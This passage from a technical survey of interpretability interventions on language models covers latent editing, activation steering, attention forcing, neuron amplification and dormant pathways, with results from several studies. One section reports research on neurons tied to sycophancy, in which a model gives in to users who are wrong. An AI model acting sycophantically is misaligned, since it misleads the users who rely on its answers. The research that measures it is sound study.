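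The agreement test is easier than the others. Its 147 latents cover the stream after every one of the model's six layers, including the last, so part of the edit is made just before the output, whereas the entity experiments changed one direction at one token in the middle of a much larger model. The agreement result is good evidence that high fractions are achievable when a component carries the behaviour, but it is a less useful guide to how high a single direction should score.

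### How the value gets written

"Set the latent to 7" is an incomplete instruction because many different changes to the residual stream would give the latent that value. An autoencoder's encoder reads the latent's value from the stream, and its decoder holds the direction that the latent contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the stream.

Suppose a stream has two entries, (x, y), and an encoder computes a latent's value as x + y. To raise that value by 2, a researcher can add either (2, 0) or (1, 1) to the stream. If the next layer uses only x, the first edit has twice the effect of the second, even though both give the latent the same value.

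Che and Li compared two such rules on the agreement latents. The decoder update adds the requested change along each latent's decoder direction. Because the latents overlap, the encoder then outputs values slightly different from those requested. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the stream that makes the encoder output the requested values almost exactly.

| Update rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
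|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 |

The decoder update reproduced the behaviour better than the other rule, even though the other rule hit the requested values far more precisely. Later layers take the stream as input, not the encoder's output, so precise values at the encoder don't guarantee that those layers receive the right input. Both rules gave the right verb preference on about 99% of pairs, so counting only which verb won would have hidden the difference. The average error in the size of that preference was 0.60 logits with the decoder update and 1.48 with the other rule.

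For a single direction v the choice is simpler. The researcher can set the stream's projection to the value q from the other prompt and leave everything at right angles to v alone:

h → h + (q − h·v)v, with v of length 1.

When Che and Li tried to edit the familiarity directions through an autoencoder's decoder, about three quarters of the resulting change, measured by length, was at right angles to the intended direction. Setting the projection directly reduced this to about 1%.

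Two checks catch most mistakes in writing values to a component. Writing back the value the component already has on a prompt should change nothing, and reading the component after an edit should return roughly the requested value.

### Steering vectors and the model's own state

Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging activations on prompts where the model does a task, so people tend to assume that adding the vector puts the model in the same state as when it does the task by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing steering to the model's own activations.

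Shih and colleagues used prompts that give ten worked examples, such as English words with Spanish translations, and then a new word. A shuffled version pairs the same answers with the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. To build the steering vector, they found the attention heads that do most to restore the task and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. They then added the vector at the last token of shuffled prompts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing present tense to past and Llama 3.1 8B on translating English to Spanish. For each model, they used separate prompts to find a layer and a strength at which steering worked well, then ran the comparison on 64 new prompts.

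Every shuffled prompt has a correct version, so the natural change can be measured as the difference between the two prompts' streams at the same layer and token. In Qwen, this difference had a median length of 2.74, and the steering vector was 77 times as long, at 210.80. In Llama, the lengths were 0.78 and 20.22, a ratio of 26.

The table shows how much each edit raised the right answer relative to an alternative. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying the last token's stream from the correct prompt after every remaining layer. This copying produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models.

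| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's stream, copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change, stretched to the full size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, at the full size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's steering vector, at the full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
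| Random direction, at the full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the model's actual state at the steering layer did almost nothing, so full-size steering can't be working by recreating that state. The second row adds less than it seems to, because an effect proportional to the vector's length would give similar numbers. Shrinking the vector 77 times in Qwen would leave 0.544/77 = 0.007, exactly the measured result. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, which is inside the interval for the measured 0.017. Natural amounts of this direction may therefore be too small to matter, with no separate mechanism that starts only at high strength.

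The one-layer patch could also fail even if the model does form a task state, because that state may exist somewhere else or be built later. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied them are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. In an ordinary run, those heads haven't produced any output by layers 7 and 8. The patch also left all earlier tokens as they were in the shuffled prompt, so later heads could still attend to the wrong examples.

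Shih and colleagues tested whether early steering works only by prompting the next few layers to compute the proper state. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, while keeping everything the layers in between had computed from it. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector late in the network (layers 22 to 24 in Qwen, 18 to 25 in Llama). The models therefore kept depending on the added vector itself for most of the forward pass.

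The last four rows are the same-size controls. In Llama, only the task's own vector helped. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions, including the vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the task's own vector, and even a random direction had some effect. Without those controls, the Qwen vector would have looked like a past-tense signal. Each model was tested on only one task at one layer, so the difference can't be attributed to the models themselves.

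### An edit that the model computes from

One edit in the same study behaves as a natural state should. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which each move changes a state, training it to write down the new state every time. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves so far. Since the rules are known, anyone can work out which state should follow from any other.

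They edited the stream at the token where the model had just written the current bit. They added the difference between the average stream for the opposite bit and the average for the written one, limited to 16 dimensions, and left the written token unchanged. If those dimensions hold the state, the model should apply the next move to the opposite bit instead of the one it wrote. It did so on 80% of the test items under one set of rules and 91% under another. Edits limited to 16 random dimensions had this effect on about 2%.

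A crude push towards one answer could also score well on that test, so the team kept the edit and changed the next move. The model's next state changed to match the move, which a fixed push can't achieve. The state that fitted the actual move led the alternative by 57 percentage points under the first set of rules and 68 under the second. The team also copied in the stream from a real run whose next state conflicted with the one the current move required. The model followed the current move 80% and 90% of the time under the two sets of rules.

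Versions of the model that had never learned to write intermediate states responded to the edit at chance level. The result also held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94%. The method is limited to tasks with known rules for what follows from what. Most behaviours that people want to explain, including abstaining and refusing, have no such rules.

The puzzle also allowed a direct comparison between the state edit and steering. Under the first set of rules, a steering vector built from attention heads produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out items, not far below the 80% for the state edit. But the steering vector was more than twice as long as the state edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that hold the state. Two edits can therefore produce similar answers even when only one of them acts mainly on the dimensions that hold the relevant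 information.

### Dormant pathways

As with resample ablation, a natural value can still conflict with the rest of the run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a model's activations have two entries and always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, so the model never produces this combination even though it can produce each entry separately.

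This is often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is harmful when the odd combination activates a part of the model that is inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens with an edit of ordinary size. Adding the average difference between two classes flips the network's answer, and on some inputs the whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

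Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already found a version of the problem in language models. Their toy network shows how it works. For an input x, three hidden units take the values

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x, and the output is 2·H2 + H3.

In a normal run, the output is x, which comes from H3. H1 changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. H2 would affect the output, but it is always 0. We can run the network on input 1 and patch in the value from input 5 along a direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of H1, but the patch writes half of H1's difference into each unit. H1 goes from 1 to 3, H2 goes from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. A perfect patch would give the same output, but here H3 still has its old value and the change comes from H2, which has no effect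 in normal runs.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task and distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that has the greatest effect when patched. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

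| What they patched | MLP hidden units, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The results for the residual-stream direction are consistent, but those for the MLP direction are not. Replacing all the MLP layer's hidden units also replaces any information the layer holds about name order, yet this slightly strengthened the original answer, so it is hard to believe that a direction inside that layer normally carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch in GPT-2 XL, where patching learned directions in MLP layers switched one recalled fact for another, while patching the full layer had almost no effect.

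The result is limited to directions inside an MLP that were found by searching for a large effect. The model's main signal can bypass the MLP through the residual stream. At a given token, everything from earlier layers has to pass through the stream, so a direction there has no such bypass, which is why Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there. Che and Li also made their edits in the stream, but they point out that values that are natural individually can still form an unnatural combination.

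Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how networks represent information, which a good method should discover. They also show that the test in the table's second row can reject a sound direction. In the toy network, H3 is clearly the unit that carries the signal, but its direction includes a part that the output weights ignore. Patching without that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the effect. They also consider the experiments weak. The 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer on 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. In the fact experiment, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

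The objection to the second-row test is right, and that test isn't enough on its own. But the objection doesn't apply to the third row, where replacing the whole layer had no helpful effect. Wu and colleagues also got nearly the same numbers when they repeated the search, with 4% of answers changed in the MLP and 70% in the stream. The two sides agree about where the information is, but not about what to call the rest or how often it is a concern.

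*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) has the best evidence on that last point. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but Liu and Chen knew exactly which edits worked through them. Learned directions readily worked through the planted pathways. When the pathways drove individual neurons out of their usual range, between 81% and 100% of the directions' successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways.

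Checking that an edited activation looks natural didn't help on that task. By two common distance measures, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded without it. A downstream check worked much better. It reruns the edited prompt while holding every later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears.

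This check found few problems in the original models, where nothing had been planted. At most 0.8% of successful standard edits (whole patches, average differences and learned directions) depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a search on Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and Chen barred from the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons.

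The check usually misses unusual combinations of neuron values when each neuron stays within its own range, like the point (1, 1) outside the circle. Some of the planted pathways produced such combinations, and the check flagged at most 2.6% of the successes that came through them. It is not known how often ordinary models contain such pathways.

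## Amplifying attention heads and neurons

Multiplying the output of an attention head or neuron can test whether the component already does the right thing, but too weakly to matter. Removal can't test this, because if removing a head changes nothing, the head may be doing a useful operation at a hundredth of the necessary strength, or it may be doing something unrelated. Multiplying its output should help in the first case but not in the second.

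### A weak operation or a different one

Dahiya and Blondin ran this test on a head partway through training. They tested Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task at checkpoints saved during training. The models get worse at the task before they get better. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, where chance is 50%. Its average logit difference is −0.753, compared with +3.790 at the end of training.

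In the finished model, head L8H9 lowers the score of the repeated name, and replacing its output with an average reduces the model's performance by 2.66 logits. At step 2,000, the head hardly affects the name's score. It may already be suppressing the name very faintly, or it may not have learned to do so yet. Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by up to 16. In a separate experiment, they copied the head's finished weights into the early model and ran it normally.

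| Edit at step 2,000 | Logit difference | Share of the gap to the finished model closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.753 | |
| Output × 2 | −0.744 | 0.2% |
| Output × 4 | −0.720 | 0.7% |
| Output × 8 | −0.655 | 2.2% |
| Output × 16 | −0.535 | 4.8% |
| Finished weights copied in | +0.849 | 35.3% |

Accuracy was only 36.3% at the highest multiplier but reached 68.7% with the finished weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, multiplying the corresponding head's output by 16 closed 3% of the gap, while copying in its finished weights closed 68%. As a control, Dahiya and Blondin copied in the finished weights of eight randomly chosen heads, which widened the gap by 4.7% in the smaller model and closed 10.7% of it in the larger one. They concluded that the early head is not a scaled-down version of the finished one.

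The multiplication results alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The early head's direct effect on the repeated name's logit is −0.034 and the finished head's is −6.22, so the early head's output would have to be multiplied by about 180 to match the finished head's effect. If the trend in the table continued, a multiplier of about 50 would bring the logit difference to zero. Dahiya and Blondin didn't multiply any other head's output for comparison, so the small gain might not be specific to this head.

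Requiring the logit difference to rise above chance is also too strict a test. When Dahiya and Blondin inserted the finished head's actual output into the early 160-million-parameter model, the logit difference rose by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for a control head with an output of similar size. The average had started at −0.753, so it was still negative. Amplifying the early head's output to 16 times its size raised it by 0.218, more than a third as much as the finished head's output did (15% as much in the larger model). The early output therefore seems to contain a trace of the right signal.

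The stronger evidence comes from where the head looks. At step 2,000, L8H9 gives 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name, and in the finished model it gives 93.4%. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads, the early output is

0.009 × (what it reads at the second mention) + 0.991 × (what it reads elsewhere, on average).

Multiplying by 100 would bring the first weight close to its finished value, but it would also make everything else a hundred times larger, and no multiplier would change the proportions. The early head therefore does a different operation, in that it reads mostly from the wrong places. A thousand steps later, 84.9% of its attention was on the second mention, and the model had begun to recover.

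Copying the weights changed both where the head attends and what it outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. One way to find out would be to force the early head to attend to the second mention while leaving its other weights alone.

### Forcing a head's attention

*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of edit to models that translate from English. German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the gender of the noun it stands for, which may be in an earlier sentence. After "The lamp fell", for example, the translation of "It broke" must use "sie", because "Lampe" is feminine. The test gives the model several translations that differ only in the pronoun and counts how often the model assigns the highest probability to the correct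 one.

For one head at a time, the researchers fixed the share of attention, C, that went from the pronoun to a relevant word such as the noun. A head computes a score for every token and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If the relevant word has n tokens, each of them gets the new score

log[ C / (n(1 − C)) × S ],

where S is the sum of exp(score) over all other tokens. Those tokens keep their scores and divide the remaining 1 − C in the same proportions as before. If a head gave the noun a weight of 0.2 and two other words 0.5 and 0.3, setting C to 0.99 would leave the other two with about 0.006 and 0.004. Unlike multiplying the output, this edit can change its direction.

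Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, a follow-up by the same group, separate three claims about a head's function:

- The head attends to the relevant word: its average weight there is high in the unedited model.
- The task needs that attention: accuracy falls when C is 0.01.
- More of it helps: accuracy rises when C is 0.99.

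The original study gives examples of heads that fit different combinations of these claims, but doesn't count how many heads support each one. The examples below come from two translation models, OPUS-MT and the larger NLLB-200, translating into German.

| Head | Attends? | At 0.01 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder layer 6, head 4 (OPUS-MT) | Yes | Falls by over 10 points | Rises by over 5 points |
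| Decoder layer 9, head 9 (NLLB-200) | Yes | Falls | No gain |
| Encoder layer 12, head 4 (NLLB-200) | Yes | No clear change | No clear change |
| Encoder layer 2, head 8 (OPUS-MT) | No | No clear change | Rises by up to 2 points |

The encoder reads the English text and the decoder writes the translation. High attention did not reliably predict whether the other two claims held. Mąka and colleagues identified six heads in OPUS-MT that attended strongly from the translated pronoun to the English one, but only two responded to the edits.

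Removal wouldn't identify the head in the last row, because that head already doesn't attend to the relevant word. Its gain at 0.99 shows that it can pass on useful information about the noun when forced to attend to it. That doesn't make the head part of how the model normally chooses a pronoun, and Mąka and colleagues describe such heads as underutilised.

Forcing a head to attend to one word takes attention away from others. For that reason, Mąka and colleagues disregarded falls in accuracy when they set the attention weight to 0.99. But taking attention away from other words could also raise accuracy, if the head had been attending to a misleading noun. A useful control would force the same head to attend to an uninformative word. If accuracy rose just as much, attention to the relevant word wouldn't explain the improvement.

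The gains don't seem to come from damaging the model. The researchers trained the strongest OPUS-MT head to attend more to the noun, changing only the weights that determine where it attends. In the version that translates single sentences, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 86.4%, almost as high as with forced attention (87.2%). A standard measure of translation quality barely changed, from 32.42 to 32.39.

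Edits also have less room to raise a score that is already high. On English-to-French translation, where NLLB-200 scored 92% to 95% without them, the edits had smaller effects. In the follow-up, Maka and colleagues also tried the Mary-and-John task on EuroLLM 1.7B, which gets 99.9% of the answers right, so they measured the logit difference instead of accuracy. Forcing the attention of one head raised the logit difference by more than 57%.

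If a head already attends strongly and raising its attention to 0.99 doesn't improve accuracy, it may already be contributing as much as it can. In that case, accuracy should fall when its attention drops below the usual level. Maka and colleagues tested two such heads in EuroLLM at settings from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no significant change in accuracy. They suspect that other heads provide the same information. Lowering attention in all the suspected heads at once would test this.

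### Ten neurons and a misleading label

Amplification can also show that a component has the wrong name. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons behind sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. They compared prompts with true and false premises and gave each neuron the score

importance = c × Δa,

where Δa is the change in its activation between the two prompts and c is how strongly its output favours "No" over "Yes".

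In Qwen3.5-2B, zeroing 20 neurons cut the rate at which the model gave in to the user over several turns from 36.7% to 0%. Zeroing them also made the model less likely to correct false claims in a single turn, and doubling ten neurons raised its rate of factual correction from 52% to 88%. If these neurons simply produced sycophantic agreement, as the first result alone would suggest, doubling them should have made the model correct false claims less often.

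Liu and colleagues call this a second-guessing circuit, which fits the results better. If the neurons make the model less likely to accept whatever has just been asserted, they would lead it both to correct a user's false claims and to abandon its own right answers when the user objects. Removing them would then reduce both behaviours. Doubling them should also make the model give in more often over several turns, so a developer who wanted fewer false agreements could end up with a model that is easier to talk out of a correct answer.

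The results on giving in come from only 30 questions. The 36.7% rate is 11 of them, and a true rate of around 10% could still produce none. The correction test is larger, with 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its rate started at 52%, so it had plenty of room to rise or fall. The two edits changed different numbers of neurons, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.

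The most important control for the doubling result is a set of prompts with true premises. The method selects neurons partly for their effect on "No" and "Yes", so doubling them might make the model dispute every claim, which would also raise its score on false ones. Doubling ten unrelated neurons with similar activations would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

Doubling a neuron can also contradict its ranking, just as it can push the opposite way from a patch, because the ranking uses the change in the neuron's activation between two prompts, while doubling depends on its activation on one of them. If a neuron with a positive c goes from −3 with a true premise to −1 with a false one, it ranks as favouring "No", but doubling it on the false premise changes its activation to −2, which favours "Yes". Researchers should therefore check the sign of a neuron's activation on the test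 prompts before doubling it.

### Good neurons, bad neurons and the threshold explanation

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) zeroed and doubled "good" neurons, which help with a task, and "bad" neurons, which hinder it. They used multiple-choice questions on four tasks: naming types of entity, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. In each experiment they edited about 100 neurons, at most 0.03% of those in the feed-forward blocks. The table shows the average change in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

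| Edit | LLaMA 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero good neurons | −42.1% | −46.0% | −22.8% |
| Double good neurons | +14.3% | +19.3% | +7.9% |
| Zero bad neurons | +10.8% | +19.3% | +3.7% |
| Double bad neurons | −44.6% | −28.9% | −26.0% |

If researchers had tested only the good neurons, they might have concluded that removal is more powerful than amplification. The bad neurons show the reverse, with doubling having the larger effect in every model. What the results have in common is that making the model worse was easier than making it better. (The gain of 10.8% is slightly generous, because the average counts one task where the edit backfired as zero.)

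Editing random neurons, or the neurons with the highest activations, changed average accuracy by less than 1% in the intended direction. So the effects depend on which neurons were edited, not just on how many or how active they were.

A simple ceiling doesn't explain why editing neurons lowered LLaMA 2 7B's score more than it raised it. Each task's test set contained 50 questions that the model could answer and 50 that it couldn't, so the score could rise or fall by 50 points. Li and colleagues counted a question as answered if the model got at least two of three shuffled versions right. When they edited good and bad neurons together, the score fell to about 17% on average in the harmful direction and rose to about 66% in the helpful one.

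But 17% is close to chance. With four options, a model that guesses independently gets at least two of three versions right 15.6% of the time. The harmful edits therefore removed nearly all measurable ability, perhaps partly by disrupting how the model answers multiple-choice questions in general. To improve, the model had to answer questions it had previously failed, and larger activations may not help if it lacks the necessary knowledge.

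Amplifying neurons can make wrong options more likely too, so their probabilities also need to be measured. On 300 questions about entity types, amplifying neurons chosen by an earlier method raised the probability of the right option by 139% on average, but raised that of the wrong options by 106%. Amplifying the good neurons that Li and colleagues had found raised the probability of the right option by 155% and lowered that of the wrong options by 23%. The two edits look similar if only the right option is measured, but only the second clearly separates it from the wrong ones.

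Li and colleagues try to explain a different asymmetry, in how edits affect other tasks. After they set aside neurons shared between tasks, harmful edits to one task's neurons mostly affected that task, while helpful edits sometimes improved other tasks as well.

Their explanation is a threshold. Suppose tasks X and Y could both use some ability, but it is too weak for Y to use at its normal level. Weakening it harms X and leaves Y unchanged, while strengthening it can push it past the threshold and help both. With a normal strength of 0.8 and a threshold of 1 for Y, the results might look like this:

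| Multiplier | Task X: α × 0.8 | Task Y: the part of α × 0.8 above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues describe this explanation as intuitive and leave a theoretical one to future work. They haven't identified the shared ability or measured a threshold. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, including a backup that hides the effect of removal on Y. Removing the suspected backup first would help distinguish these two explanations. Removing the original component should then affect Y if the backup had been compensating for its removal, but not if the component was below a threshold.

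A finer sweep of multipliers would also help, because doubling alone can't show whether there is a threshold above which Y improves. In the example, Y should stay flat until the multiplier reaches 1.25 and then start to improve.

In the paper's experiments on LLaMA 2 7B, edits that improved sentiment accuracy by 10.7% lowered commonsense reasoning accuracy by 11.8%, and edits that improved commonsense reasoning accuracy by 10.7% lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. A threshold can explain why strengthening a shared ability helps another task or leaves it unchanged, but not why it makes that task worse. The same neurons may help with one task and interfere with the other, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only for a particular task.

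## Steering directions and features both ways: where the opposite behaviour appears

The strength of a behaviour often does not rise and fall with the amount of a direction in the residual stream. If it did, adding the direction would strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it or projecting it out would weaken it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a comparison of steering across many behaviours, cites earlier findings that models are often easier to steer one way than the other, and that for some concepts a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

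### Opposite effects

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a case that went as expected. The researchers computed a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model for a failure in which the model's answers derail. Steering with the direction produced the failure. They then projected the direction out at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore it after an edit at one layer. They ran this test twice, computing the direction from one half of the items each time.

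| Edit | Derailed answers, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Project out the direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Project out a random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers but hardly affected how many derailed. The directions extracted from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of items. Some answers still derailed after the extracted direction was removed, which suggests that it accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

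The effects of steering in opposite directions can look unequal just because of the baseline used for comparison. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories, at six strengths and with 100 random seeds. It compared steering each way with no steering and with steering along a random direction. The random direction wasn't a neutral baseline, because it lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32. The first row below gives the paper's figures, and the second is calculated from them.

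| Compared with | Add, 16 | Subtract, 16 | Add, 32 | Subtract, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The random direction | +23.7 | −17.8 | +33.9 | −24.9 |
| No steering | +17.1 | −24.4 | +26.1 | −32.7 |

Adding the direction has the larger effect in the first row, but subtracting it does in the second. Perhaps any edit of this size makes social events slightly rarer, which would make subtraction look stronger and addition look weaker. At strength 8, only subtraction had a statistically significant effect compared with no steering, but both addition and subtraction did compared with the random direction. Without that control, a researcher using strength 8 would have reported that the direction works only when subtracted. However, one random direction is weak evidence for a correction, since another might have raised the rate.

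### When pushing works and removal doesn't

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether a single direction controls which language a model writes in. For each layer, Srivastav ran 10,000 or more pairs of translated sentences through the model, found the main directions along which the activations varied, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The steering edit was

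h → h + αΔd,

where d is that direction, with length 1, and Δ is the average gap between the two languages along it. Setting α = 1 therefore moves a typical Chinese activation to where a typical English one would be. Removal sets the position along d to the average over both languages.

When Qwen 3.5-2B received Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters it wrote were Chinese. Steering towards English worked across much of the network, and at layer 18 with α = 2 it cut this share to 0.3%. Removing the direction at an early or middle layer left the share close to 89%. Removal had a strong effect only at the final layer, where it cut the share to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets that drop as the model falling back on English, not as proof that it depends on this one direction.

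The two edits differ greatly in size. The average over both languages lies halfway between them, so removal moves a typical activation by only half the gap. Here is where each edit would leave a typical Chinese activation, with Chinese at −0.5 and English at +0.5:

| Edit | Final position | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steering, α = 1 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Steering, α = 2 | +1.5 | 2 |

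At α = 2, steering moves the activation four times as far as removal does, and well past a typical English value. Steering at α = 0.5 is the fair comparison because it moves the activation as far as removal does. If it also had no effect in the early and middle layers, the apparent asymmetry would be due to the difference in how far the two interventions moved the activation.

The same problem arises whenever researchers treat subtraction as a strong form of removal. Projection sets the component along a direction to zero, but subtraction can make it negative. If a stream's component along a "minus sign" direction is 2 and a researcher subtracts 6, the result is −4, which may affect later layers like a strong signal for a plus sign.

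Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied almost exactly this case in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. Language models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation, do the rest correctly, and so get the wrong answer. The team collected such errors from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the opposite sign.

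In every model, layers in the last quarter of the network contributed most to the lead. Yet removing the sign direction from any single layer had almost no effect, except in the final layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Removing it from five layers together cut Llama's lead by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals. Several layers seem to write the same signal, so the others still supply it after it is removed from one.

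Subtracting the direction at these late layers had much larger effects on the sign itself. These are the results at the highest of three doses:

| Model | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integrals | Correct minus broken, determinants | Correct plus broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35% | 81% | 95% | 0% |
| Gemma | 39% | 54% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral | 34% | 76% | 63% | 79% |
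| Qwen | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| Phi | 3% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so the effect depends on the direction and not just the size of the edit. The edit affects minus signs whether or not they are errors. In Llama, it broke nearly all the correct minus signs and none of the correct plus signs. Testing only on wrong answers might have made this look like an error-correcting direction. Shih and colleagues found something similar when they kept a task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label, so the vector wasn't simply a signal for the correct answer.

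Both edits had little effect on Phi-4. Removing the direction from all of its last 16 layers lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.28 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works on layers that always push for a minus sign, and fails on layers that reinforce whichever sign the model already favours. But Llama, their clearest example of the reinforcing kind, had the highest flip rate on integrals, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A simpler explanation is that Phi-4's lead is large and about 15 layers contribute to it.

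Differences in edit size can't explain every case in which adding works and removal doesn't. With Llama's familiarity direction, described earlier, researchers produced abstention by adding a natural value but hardly reduced abstention by removing that value, even though the two edits were the same size.

### The same failure from both signs

Strong steering in either direction near the end of a network often breaks the text. Srivastav tested steering at every layer for 20 combinations of model and language direction. In all 20, strong enough steering in the later layers made the text repetitive, typically from about three quarters of the way through the network. The model usually put most of its probability on a few tokens.

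A measure of the target behaviour can miss this. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering from English to Chinese made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%. Strong steering raised the share of Chinese reasoning to 100%, but no response contained a valid final answer.

At a suitable layer, the effect did depend on the direction. At layer 18 with α = 5, steering English prompts towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. On Chinese prompts, steering towards English left 0.1% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 86.6% for the random direction.

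### Suppressing one answer and producing another

Random edits don't always look so harmless. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) worked with attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another and the answer. The latents came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, one that breaks up the computation of the MLP layers. They automatically sorted Gemma 2 2B's latents into groups with labels such as "Texas" or "say Austin", then tested the labels by trying to swap one answer for another.

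One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, which is Indianapolis. The researchers suppressed the latents labelled with Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital. If the labels were right, the model should have answered "Saint Paul". As a control, they made the same edits to the same number of randomly chosen latents in the same layers, excluding the labelled groups.

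| Question | Original answer gone: labelled | Original answer gone: random | Target answer appears: labelled | Target answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Author of the book with a character | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

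In three of the four tasks, random latents suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. The random latents almost never produced the target, though. A researcher who measured only suppression would have learned very little about whether the labels were right.

Birardi and Paulo explain the gap as a difference between coverage and specificity. To suppress an answer, an edit has to disturb enough of the computation behind it, almost regardless of what the edited latents represent. Producing a particular new answer requires amplifying latents that represent that answer and raise its logit above every other token's. When they tried to change an answer about Vermont to Topeka, the capital of Kansas, the model instead named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas. The latents seemed to represent Kansas cities in general, which was enough to displace the original answer but not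 to produce Topeka.

The two outcomes also differ in how easily they can happen by chance. If an edit scrambled the model so badly that it picked one of the 50 state capitals at random, the original answer would disappear 98% of the time and the target would appear 2% of the time. This 96-point gap would exist even if the model responded to removal and amplification in the same way.

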